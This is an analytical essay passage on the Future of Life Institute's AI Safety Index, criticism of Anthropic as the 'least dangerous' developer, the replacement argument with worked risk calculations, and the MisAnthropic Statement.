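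Elmore called Joe Carlsmith a sellout. In November 2025, Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a large grantmaking organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models and the document that describes it. He had written that the technology such companies are building has a significant probability of destroying humanity's future, which for Elmore makes the decision worse. Carlsmith could reply that if Claude is going to exist anyway, its character matters a great deal, and someone who takes the danger seriously should help to shape it.

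Elmore also criticizes people who only write about the companies. She described Mowshowitz's work as "the definition of regulatory capture", a term for regulators who come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. Mowshowitz isn't a regulator, so she presumably meant that someone who spends so long weighing companies' good and bad decisions comes to share their perspective. His coverage of a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic is some evidence against this. He judged that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. That conclusion required comparing the bill's details with existing laws, and it did not help Anthropic.

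Condemning everyone equally is also hard in practice. Elmore describes Anthropic as the "final boss", the last and hardest enemy in a video game, and says the most intense conflicts are usually with people who agree with you about nearly everything else. A company whose employees share many of a critic's fears may therefore attract more criticism than one whose employees don't.

In *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, the blogger awestover recalls criticising Amodei for working on superintelligence even though Amodei put the chance of something like human extinction at around 25%, and now considers it a mistake to have singled out Anthropic. In the post, awestover asks people who make AI more capable to move into safety work or leave the field. Those who will do neither should work at Anthropic, or failing that at Google DeepMind, awestover says, because those companies have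 safety teams and a better safety culture than OpenAI. This advice ranks the companies, but only for people who have rejected the first two suggestions. Someone who heard only the ranking could mistake it for encouragement to join these companies.

Elmore's allies have doubts about her methods too. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, mostly agrees with her about the danger but objected to her speculating about people's motives and asked whether she was alienating allies for little benefit. Accusing people of endangering all of humanity may also lead a listener to decide that violence is justified. After an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that campaign groups were facing questions. Stop AI, which protests at AI companies' headquarters, said that the accused man had joined its public forum months earlier and asked whether speaking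 about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone firmly told him yes. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, argued that the attack made nonviolent protest more important because it gives people something else to do.

Elmore now spends less time confronting the companies. She moved from San Francisco to Washington because PauseAI US has shifted from protesting outside AI companies' offices to helping voters talk to their representatives. This fits her view of the companies, since she doesn't expect them to reform and so has more reason to talk to legislators. She says that between 60% and 80% of the public supports the group's positions, depending on the question.

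Legislators will still need someone to judge safety practices. PauseAI US wants a treaty that pauses frontier development until it is safe to proceed, and somebody would have to decide when it is safe. No AGI, another group at the 2024 protest, avoids this problem by opposing human-level AI even if it could be made safe, partly because it fears that people's lives would lose their meaning. PauseAI is open to such AI if companies can develop it safely. It can refuse to say which company is the most careful today, but its proposal requires an absolute standard that a company could one day meet.

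## What follows from being the least dangerous developer

Suppose Anthropic really is the least dangerous frontier developer, as its first place in July suggests. An engineer might conclude that Anthropic is a good place to work, a business might decide that it should buy Claude instead of ChatGPT, and a senator might conclude that the company should help write the law. All three start from the least-bad judgement, that one developer is less dangerous than the available alternatives, but each conclusion also requires another premise.

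| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Hope that it wins, if someone must | Its lead in the ranking comes from things that would matter at the finish |
| Work there | The job reduces the danger by more than it speeds up development, and by more than the person could achieve elsewhere |
| Buy from it | The money would otherwise have gone to a more dangerous developer |
| Invest in it | The money helps it overtake more dangerous rivals without making the whole race faster |
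| Favour it in policy | It will stay more careful once it has the favour, and its advice serves the public |

Of the conclusions someone might draw from Anthropic being the least dangerous developer, the hope that it wins needs the least justification. Someone can hope that Anthropic reaches superintelligence before xAI and still campaign to stop the whole race. But the July index gives little reason to prefer that Anthropic get there before OpenAI, since the two companies tied on existential safety.

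Whether to work at Anthropic depends heavily on the job. Carlsmith went there to help shape Claude's character. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining in October 2024 to research ways of training AI to operate a computer, then leading a team that built research infrastructure. Anthropic's safety rank is the same for both people, but work like Zarkesh's mainly makes models more capable and research faster.

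The effect of buying from or investing in the least dangerous developer depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. A business that buys Claude adds to the industry's revenue if it has never paid for AI, but not if it is switching from ChatGPT. One of Anthropic's early investors has argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, so the company would have found other backers. If that is right, buying its shares does little harm, but it also does little to help the safer company win.

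Favouring a company in policy means trusting it to influence the rules that govern it. Vendrov (2026), who worked at Anthropic, recalls in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* that the company's policy team explicitly aimed to be the US government's most trusted adviser on AI. An adviser with a product to sell has a conflict of interest, even if its product is the safest available.

Judging a company the least dangerous developer can also change that company. Zarkesh points out that anyone who expects Anthropic to do more good than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Zarkesh left Anthropic in 2026,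 partly from doubt that the world was better off with the company in it.

Critics noticed the same reasoning in a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has accepted that the company could have handled that comment better. The reasoning has no obvious stopping point, because if being safer is a reason to be first, almost anything that helps the company to be first can pass for a safety measure.

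### The replacement argument

Most defences of a careful frontier developer rely on the replacement argument, which holds that someone else will build the technology anyway. Staying out therefore doesn't prevent the danger and only leaves the technology in less careful hands. The better versions of this argument don't depend entirely on the careful company finishing first.

Amodei set out his version, which he calls the "race to the top", in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies in the interest of AI safety. He argued that one company can raise standards across the industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Rivals can't easily call a practice impractical when their strongest competitor follows it.

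Amodei also listed choices from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. They included supporting California's SB 53, blocking dangerous biology requests very strictly, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and falling out with the Pentagon over military uses. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

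CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. A frontier company can also do safety research on the most capable models before outsiders have access to them.

CA23 infers a more ambitious plan from what Anthropic does. The company would race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use the time its lead gave it to research how to control the next step. CA23's main doubt is whether Anthropic would have much time, since its lead currently looks likely to be less than a month. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei argued for a similar approach at OpenAI in 2019, when he wanted to build a much larger language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately.

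Evidence that a careful company improves its rivals' safety practices is hard to interpret. Other developers now have safety frameworks resembling Anthropic's, but *Two Anthropics*, an essay updated in August 2026, suggests this could be because they all face similar pressure from regulators. Bad practices can also spread the same way as good ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a cycle in which weaker safety commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further. If rivals copy Anthropic because it is at the frontier, they may also copy it when it weakens its commitments. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical analysis of the company's revised safety framework, Anthropic now says more openly than before that it will keep up with competitors even if that means an unsafe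 release.

Anthropic's influence on regulation is similarly mixed. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. But the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) says that Anthropic refused to back an earlier California bill until legislators had removed key provisions. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Anthropic's Jack Clark objected that small companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. The bill's author replied that it applied only to companies spending over $100 million on computing for a final training run. Anyone defending the replacement argument has to count the unhelpful episodes as well as the helpful ones.

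### When a safer company makes the world less safe

Suppose one company is on course to build superintelligence, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. A more careful company enters the race and has an even chance of finishing first. Competition makes both companies hurry, which raises the incumbent's risk from 30% to 36% and the entrant's from 20% to 26%. The total risk is now half of 36% plus half of 26%, or 31%.

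The entrant is safer than its rival, even compared with the rival before the race sped up, but the world was one percentage point better off without the entrant.

Small changes to the numbers reverse the result:

| Case | Incumbent's risk | Entrant's risk | Entrant's chance of finishing first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 30% | n/a | n/a | 30% |
| Entry, as above | 36% | 26% | 50% | 31% |
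| The race speeds up less | 32% | 22% | 50% | 27% |
| The entrant is more likely to win | 36% | 26% | 70% | 29% |
| The incumbent copies some safeguards | 32% | 26% | 50% | 29% |

If nobody copies anybody, three quantities decide whether entry helps. Let *s* be the percentage points that racing adds to each company's risk, *g* the gap between the two companies, and *p* the entrant's chance of finishing first. Then:

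change in total risk = *s* − (*p* × *g*)

In the original example this is 6 − (0.5 × 10), an increase of one point. With the same gap and rush, the entrant would need more than a 60% chance of winning for its entry to reduce the risk. Copying adds a further benefit equal to the reduction in the incumbent's risk multiplied by the chance that the incumbent wins. A law that the entrant helped to pass could lower both companies' risks if it was good, or raise them if it was bad.

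A safety ranking is, at best, evidence about the gap. It doesn't measure how much the company speeds up its rivals, which in this example matters more than anything the company does in its own laboratories. FLI cites a report by the evaluator METR as evidence that Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement has sped up AI development by a factor of nearly two. Anthropic's greater speed raises *s* only if it makes Anthropic less careful or makes its rivals hurry, so the factor of two can't be read as a value for *s*.

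The example also assumes that nothing matters after the first company builds superintelligence. If both companies eventually built it, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 53%. Entry would then be a very bad idea, unless the first company could use its position to make the second one safer or stop it.

The calculation is different for a company that already exists. Suppose the entrant closes, but the incumbent keeps hurrying because investors have now seen what the technology is worth. The risk is then 36%, compared with 31% if the entrant stays open. So closing a company can be a mistake even if founding it was one too. Closing would help only if it slowed the race, or frightened people into action, enough to bring the incumbent's risk below 31%. Whether Anthropic should have existed and whether someone should resign from it tomorrow are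 therefore separate questions that depend on different risk estimates.

### Whether others would do it anyway

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, has argued about this online with people who share many of his fears. He started from professional ethics, writing that nobody at Anthropic has a credible technical plan for controlling AI that is generally smarter than people, and that engineers in aviation or nuclear power would not keep releasing a product if their own colleagues gave it a double-digit chance of killing everyone.

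One critic asked Samin to imagine an Anthropic employee who puts the risk at 15% if Anthropic builds such AI and 30% if another company does. Campaigning for everyone to stop might be better in principle, but the employee could think it unlikely to work, or more likely to work with a frontier company behind it. Samin answered that people who believe this should say so publicly and ask the US government to stop everyone, themselves included, and he complained that they weren't doing so. His complaint is weaker since September 2026, when Amodei published an essay on the need to slow down, though FLI objects that Anthropic has kept accelerating anyway.

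Another participant pointed out that the benefit of working at Anthropic depends on whether Anthropic finishes first and whether the others then stop, as well as on the difference between 15% and 30%. The critic agreed, but suggested that the first company could still shape what people use the technology for and what rules governments make.

They also disagreed about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. One person had given up research on AI capabilities about ten years earlier and couldn't tell whether it had made any difference. Another thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could plausibly delay the technology by five to ten years if they all stopped, because most other developers were following their lead. A third argued that a company closing a multibillion-dollar business for fear of human extinction would shock the public and its rivals' employees. None of them had much evidence,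 since no frontier developer has tried stopping.

There is some historical evidence on whether others would have built frontier AI anyway. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Hao concludes from her reporting that other companies and investors, in Silicon Valley as well as China, didn't invest heavily in very large language models until ChatGPT had shown what they could do. If she is right, the claim that someone else would have done it was much less true in 2020 than it is now, when a single scorecard covers nine companies. An Anthropic employee has disputed Hao's reliability as a source on the company. But the claim tends to become truer as companies act on it, because each one that enters the race gives the next better grounds for saying the race will happen without it.

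Some of Samin's allies reject the argument even if the numbers support it. One of them wrote that if several people are about to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. On this view, racing to build something that could kill everyone is wrong in the same way, and a rule against it is valuable because people are bad at calculating the consequences of breaking it.

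A critic replied that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who is already dying. This comparison is better in one respect, since Anthropic isn't trying to kill anyone. But a surgeon normally has the patient's consent and is treating an illness, while the danger used to justify Anthropic's work comes from other developers doing the same work. The critic also argued that rules can have exceptions when other people are already breaking them, and gave the example of a country that keeps its nuclear weapons because its enemies have them.

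The moral rule is most persuasive when the expected benefit is small or doubtful. Few people would want a company to gamble with everyone's lives because it estimated that doing so would cut the risk from 31% to 29%. If a careful entrant could reliably cut the risk from 30% to 2%, staying out on principle would be much harder to justify to the people it might have saved. Nate Soares (So8res) takes a middle position. He is unsure whether building is wrong, but he is sure that it brings a duty to change the circumstances.

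### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which directly attacks the judgement that the company is the least bad AI developer. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It declares that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

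Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, supported it by charging that Anthropic pitches recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The word "quietly" is debatable, since the February change was in the news at the time.

About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* ("Just in time for the stock market launch"). They included Soares, Samin, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma. But Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement, also signed, as did the hacker and entrepreneur George Hotz, Thomas Wolf of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, which got an F in July. Other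 signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians.

Such a mixed group could agree on the statement because it doesn't ask anyone to stop building AI. An abolitionist can sign it because Anthropic is racing, and an accelerationist because Anthropic wants rules that might slow others down. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, acknowledged that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" and said they were united by the danger of a company that identifies its own dominance with the greater good. The range of names is therefore decent evidence that distrust of Anthropic's power is widespread, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic is likely to cause a catastrophe, because some signatories probably don't expect one from anybody.

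Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the statement, but it had already answered most of the charges. In September, after a researcher resigned with a warning, a spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and said the company had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October, Amodei defended the changes to Anthropic's safety framework as necessary flexibility. He also told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day.

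The nearest thing to an official answer on lobbying concerned Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals in the form of a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law. Mowshowitz thought this missed the point, because a draft bill shows what a company is asking for, and Anthropic was evidently content to ask for too little.

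The obvious objection to the statement is that it names only the top-ranked company and omits the other eight. If it works as intended, some engineers will turn down jobs at Anthropic. Those who go to xAI instead may raise the total risk, by the same reasoning that determines whether a company's entry is harmful or helpful. Nobody organises Nobel laureates to declare Mistral unsafe, so other companies also learn from the statement that a reputation for safety attracts attacks.

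The organisers explain their choice in the preamble, which accuses Anthropic's rivals of racing too but says that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That is a good reason to correct a false impression where people have one, and a warning that Mistral isn't safe would surprise fewer people. But Anthropic's self-portrayal gives little reason to think it is the most dangerous company, which a reader who sees only the three sentences could easily conclude.

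### Whether FLI's leaders were consistent

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed the statement four months after their institute ranked Anthropic first. The statement doesn't contradict the ranking, because Anthropic's grades were low.

Tegmark's comment accompanying his signature is harder to reconcile with the index. He ranked Anthropic last on recursive self-improvement, calling it "the most guilty of all the AI companies endangering everyone to enrich themselves". Both rankings could be right, because Tegmark's covers one activity and the index covers 37 indicators. But FLI thinks this activity could kill millions of people. If the worst offender can still share the top grade for existential safety, the index fails to capture something its publisher considers extremely important.

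FLI's leaders could fairly say that they had learned more since July. Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, and Anthropic disclosed in its filing for the stock market listing that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code and that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitments was not new information, because it came in February and the July panel had already taken it into account. Outside reviewers, not FLI's leaders, set the July grades, although one of the reviewers, David Krueger, also signed the statement.

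FLI's announcement of the signatures lists Anthropic's failings at length without mentioning the July result. It also quotes a line that isn't in the published statement, about curbing the company's political influence. A short explanation of how the two verdicts fit together would have helped, particularly as journalists had used the index to call Anthropic the safest AI company. If safety branding is a problem, FLI contributed to it. FLI could address this in the next index by grading how much each company accelerates the race.

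### What a safety reputation brings a company

The statement's second sentence is close to premise 3 of the objection to scorecards, that approval brings staff, money, customers and political influence. The evidence is strongest for staff. Zarkesh writes of having joined Anthropic largely because of a belief in its people's altruism and in its founding idea that those building powerful AI should understand its risks. Vendrov thinks that Anthropic wants to look good to thinkers it admires, and that it keeps hiring them. When researchers left OpenAI to found the company in 2021, prominent people in the AI safety community encouraged engineers to apply.

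These accounts come from people who care unusually strongly about safety, so they don't show how much safety matters to a typical applicant, who may care more about salary. They also concern Anthropic's reputation, not its grades. The company was attracting such people years before FLI graded any company, and a C+ may have added very little to its appeal.

Safety also mattered to some early investors, as wealthy allies of the safety community put money into Anthropic at the start. It is less clear that it matters to investors now. The statement's supporters complain that Anthropic offers investors recursive self-improvement as its competitive advantage, and FLI points to a leaked 2023 pitch about an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". If that is what Anthropic thinks investors want, they are paying for faster AI development. A safety reputation could still reassure them that the company will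 avoid lawsuits and scandals, but nobody has separated this effect from the appeal of its revenue. The success of the share offering does not show that investors disregarded the statement, because most had probably placed their orders before it came out.

A reputation for safety can lose a company sales as well as win them. Anthropic's refusal to relax its limits on military use led to a contracting dispute and a court fight with the US government. Some of the people who boycotted OpenAI over its Pentagon deal may have switched to Claude, but nobody knows how many. They were also reacting to a widely reported confrontation, which is a far more vivid signal than a letter grade.

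Political influence is the hardest effect to trace to a company's safety record. Congressional offices wanted to see Anthropic's ideas written as a bill, and Vendrov thinks the company is on track to hold a major share of power in Washington. But a company with its size and technical knowledge would get meetings whatever its safety record.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic is dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. If she is right, Anthropic must think that it can lose some of its reputation for safety without much harm, or that keeping up with rivals matters more. Khlaaf never thought Anthropic deserved that reputation, because she believes it has concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected present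 harms such as chatbot errors.

Premise 3 therefore looks true for recruiting people who worry about AI, plausible for early investment and some consumer sales, and unproven for large investors and governments. This evidence is all about reputation in general. To find out what a grade adds, a researcher could show one group of engineers a job advertisement that includes the company's place in FLI's index, show a similar group the same advertisement without it, and compare how many apply. The researcher could also ask the applicants where they would have worked otherwise.

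## Whether rankings reward relative gains while total risk stays too high

A safety ranking rewards a company for being ahead of its rivals, however dangerous they all are. A company with a large lead can cut back its testing and still rank first, and a company in second place can move up without improving if the leader gets worse. If companies care mainly about rank, they could compete on safety for years while the total risk stays far above an acceptable level.

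### When a ranking gives companies a reason to improve

A ranking gives companies the most reason to improve when their scores are close. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so a modest improvement could have lifted a company several places. By July 2026 Meta was fourth and needed 0.69 points to reach third, slightly more than it had gained since 2024.

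FLI's letter grades should help with this, because they measure companies against a fixed standard. Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B- in July 2026, so a small improvement would have raised its grade but not its rank. But the grades only help if people notice them, and FLI's July 2025 headline, on Hardin's announcement, led with one company falling behind another.

Companies also have a reason to work on whatever raises their scores with the least effort. If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, a company would gain about 0.07 points overall by starting to answer the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) survey. It would gain about 0.17 by going from nothing to full marks for its strategy for controlling superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to do. FLI describes its advice to companies as ways to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort", although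 the July 2026 list includes Anthropic restoring its pledge to pause, which could make it lose the lead in a race worth billions of dollars.

FLI hopes its index will encourage the "race to the top" that Amodei describes, in which the leader has to do something better each time its rivals catch up. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who sat on the first panel, told TIME in 2024 that such an index can highlight good practices and encourage competitors to adopt them. Relative rewards can still raise absolute standards, just as sprinters now run much faster than they did a century ago even though they win medals only for beating each other.

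A ranking can push companies to improve only if they accept its standard, because a company that thinks the ranking rewards the wrong practices has little reason to seek a higher score. Mistral, which came last in FLI's July 2026 ranking, told Axios that FLI's approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

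A race to the top also requires that companies can copy the leader without falling far behind. A company can publish a whistleblowing policy and keep building at the same speed, so its rivals lose little by doing the same. But if a company pauses, it falls behind, and its rivals gain by continuing to build. A race to the top is therefore least likely to spread pausing, the practice abolitionists most want.

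### Three developers and a 1% limit

Suppose three developers have 10%, 20% and 30% chances of causing a catastrophe, the risks are independent, and the public's risk tolerance is 1%. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 49.6%.

| Change | Total risk | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | n/a |
| The safest developer halves its risk, to 5% | 46.8% | None |
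| The most dangerous developer halves its risk, to 15% | 38.8% | It rises from third to second |
| The most dangerous developer cuts its risk to 21% | 43.1% | None |
| The safest developer lets its risk rise to 19% | 54.6% | None |

Large changes in a developer's risk can leave a ranking unchanged. The most dangerous developer can cut its risk from 30% to 21% and still come last, even though this helps the public more than twice as much as the top-ranked developer halving its risk. The top-ranked developer can also nearly double its risk without losing its place.

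The example favours pressing the worst developer over praising the best. Even if the leader eliminated its risk, the total would fall only to 44%, a smaller improvement than if the worst developer halved its risk. This is mostly because the worst developer has more risk to remove. A cut of five percentage points would bring the total to 46.8% if the leader made it and 46.0% if the worst developer did, so it would hardly matter which of them made the cut.

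Pressing the worst developer to improve therefore makes sense if it can halve its risk about as easily as the leader can. The worst developer may find this easier, because it can copy what others already do. Tegan Maharaj, one of FLI's reviewers, told TIME in 2024 that some companies were "not even doing the basics" and could simply adopt existing guidelines. But a company that has ignored the basics for years may not respond to a bad grade either.

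None of these changes brings the total close to 1%. To reach 1% with equal risk, each of the three developers would need to get down to about 0.33%, so the leader would have to become 30 times safer and the worst developer 90 times safer. Even if the other two shut down, the leader's 10% would be ten times too high.

A 1% limit is also lenient compared with limits in other dangerous industries. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has sat on all of FLI's panels, said in Cumming's announcement of the December 2025 edition that he wanted proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He said the companies admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or one in three. Spread over a decade, a one in ten risk would be about 1% a year, which is about a million times Russell's limit.

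### If the risks are linked, or only the winner matters

The three risks might not be independent. If every company controls its models with the same method, for example, one flaw in that method could make every company's controls fail. In the extreme case, whenever a safer developer fails, the more dangerous ones fail too, so the total risk equals the worst developer's 30%. Halving the leader's risk would not change the total, while halving the worst developer's risk would lower it to 20%, the middle developer's risk.

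The danger might also come only from whichever company builds superintelligence first. The total risk is then the average of the three companies' risks, weighted by each company's chance of building it first.

| Assumption | No change | Leader's risk halved | Worst developer's risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 49.6% | 46.8% | 38.8% |
| Fully linked risks | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Only the first to finish matters, with equal chances | 20% | 18.3% | 15% |
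| Only the first to finish matters, and the safest developer has an 80% chance (the others 10% each) | 13% | 9% | 11.5% |

In the last row, it is better to pressure the leader, because the risk will probably depend on its precautions. With these numbers, that is true whenever the safest developer is more than three times as likely to finish first as the most dangerous one.

The last row may be the most realistic for loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead FLI's index and also build many of the most capable models, while Mistral is last in the index and well behind in capability. An abolitionist can therefore have good reason to spend most of their time criticising Anthropic, even while accepting that Mistral's practices are much worse. The independent case is a better guide for misuse, since an attacker can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

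The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't adjust its grades for how likely a company is to build the most dangerous system. For the first edition, FLI considered giving a small bonus to companies with fewer staff or weaker models, because large companies at the frontier should arguably meet the highest standards. It dropped the idea for simplicity, according to the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

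### Four editions of FLI's index

FLI has published four editions of its index, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The table shows each company's rank, grade and score. Z.ai was called Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, C (2.13) | 1st, C+ (2.64) | 1st, C+ (2.67) | 1st, C+ (2.66) |
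| OpenAI | 3rd, D+ (1.32) | 2nd, C (2.10) | 2nd, C+ (2.31) | 2nd, C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 2nd, D+ (1.55) | 3rd, C- (1.76) | 3rd, C (2.08) | 3rd, C (2.01) |
| Meta | 6th, F (0.65) | 5th, D (1.06) | 6th, D (1.10) | 4th, D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | 4th, D (1.11) | 6th, F (0.62) | 5th, D (1.12) | 5th, D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | n/a | n/a | 8th, D- (0.98) | 6th, D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 5th, D- (0.75) | 4th, D (1.23) | 4th, D (1.17) | 7th, F (0.65) |
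| DeepSeek | n/a | 7th, F (0.37) | 7th, D (1.02) | 8th, F (0.47) |
| Mistral | n/a | n/a | n/a | 9th, F (0.33) |

The average score of the six companies that appear in every edition rose from 1.25 in 2024 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63 in July 2026. These companies seem to have made real progress that has since stalled. The average for all the companies in each edition barely changed, from 1.25 in 2024 to 1.27 in 2026, but only because FLI added companies with low scores.

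The gap between the best and worst scores among the original six companies also grew, from 1.48 points to 2.01. Meta doubled its score, but xAI and Z.ai ended below where they started, so any race to the top has not included all six.

Grades for existential safety barely moved. Only three companies have ever received anything better than an F.

| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
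|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existential safety | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI, existential safety | D- | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind, existential safety | D | D- | D | D |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The best existential safety grade was a D+ in both 2024 and 2026. OpenAI improved over that time, but only enough to match Anthropic, whose grade was the same in both years. Meanwhile, the companies' models became far more capable, so a company with a D+ probably poses a greater danger now than it did in 2024.

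Participation in the survey grew and then levelled off. In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantive answers. OpenAI declined to take part, and the other three companies pointed the Future of Life Institute to material they had already published. In summer 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI responded (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that winter. In 2026, Meta answered for the first time and xAI stopped. xAI's grade for information sharing, which includes answering the survey, fell from a C to a D.

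Tegmark may be right that the turnout shows the companies care, but FLI also made the survey much easier to complete by cutting it from 85 questions in 2024 to 35 in 2026.

### Why the scores can't show what the index caused

A company's score could rise because of better practices, a different test or different reviewers. Only four reviewers (Russell, Maharaj, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur) sat on all four panels. Since FLI lets reviewers decide how much each indicator counts, replacing one or two reviewers could change a company's grade even if the company changed nothing.

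Changes to the indicators probably mattered more. Anthropic's score rose from 2.13 to 2.64 between the first two editions, its only large rise, and all of it came from two of the six domains. Its governance grade went from a C+ to an A-, and its grade for transparency and communication, which FLI renamed information sharing, went from a D+ to an A-. FLI had rewritten the indicators in both. For example, the transparency domain covered lobbying and testimony to policymakers in 2024, but in summer 2025 it included whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. Anthropic may well have become more open in those seven months, but it's impossible to tell from the scores how much of the rise came from that and how much from the new indicators.

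DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025 and then fell by more than half. Its safety practices are unlikely to have changed that much twice in a year. The Future of Life Institute warned in the July 2025 edition that the index scored companies on norms of self-governance that are less prominent in China. In December, the institute reported that reviewers had commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese regulation requires. Some of the rise may reflect this change in how reviewers judged DeepSeek.

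There is also no comparison group, because FLI tries to grade every company at or near the frontier. The closest substitute is the spread of safety frameworks among companies it didn't grade. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Only five of the eight companies in FLI's index that December had published one, so FLI didn't grade most of the 12. This suggests that something other than FLI's grades was spreading the practice, perhaps the commitments that companies signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 or the approach of new laws. Other organisations also graded some of these companies, so scorecards in general may still have contributed.

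The next edition will be just as hard to interpret. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If more companies have auditors by the next edition, the government will have a much better claim to the credit than FLI.

### Better grades for weaker pledges

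All six companies in the first edition had signed the Seoul commitments, which included setting out when they would pause development if they couldn't manage the risks. By July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) had reported that companies had abandoned earlier voluntary commitments. A year later, FLI's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

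The grades these companies received for their safety frameworks mostly went up over the same period.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | The reviewers' finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B- | Replaced a promise to pause alone with a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | D- | C | C+ | C+ | Left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
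| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ | C+ | C | Effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions |
| Meta | F | D+ | D+ | C- | Weakened its pause commitments |

Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, and its grade rose from a C+ to a B- in the next edition. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clear definitions, tiers of risk and outside review of its risk reports. These strengths evidently outweighed the loss of the pledge, so a company looking only at the grade would have seen no penalty for dropping it.

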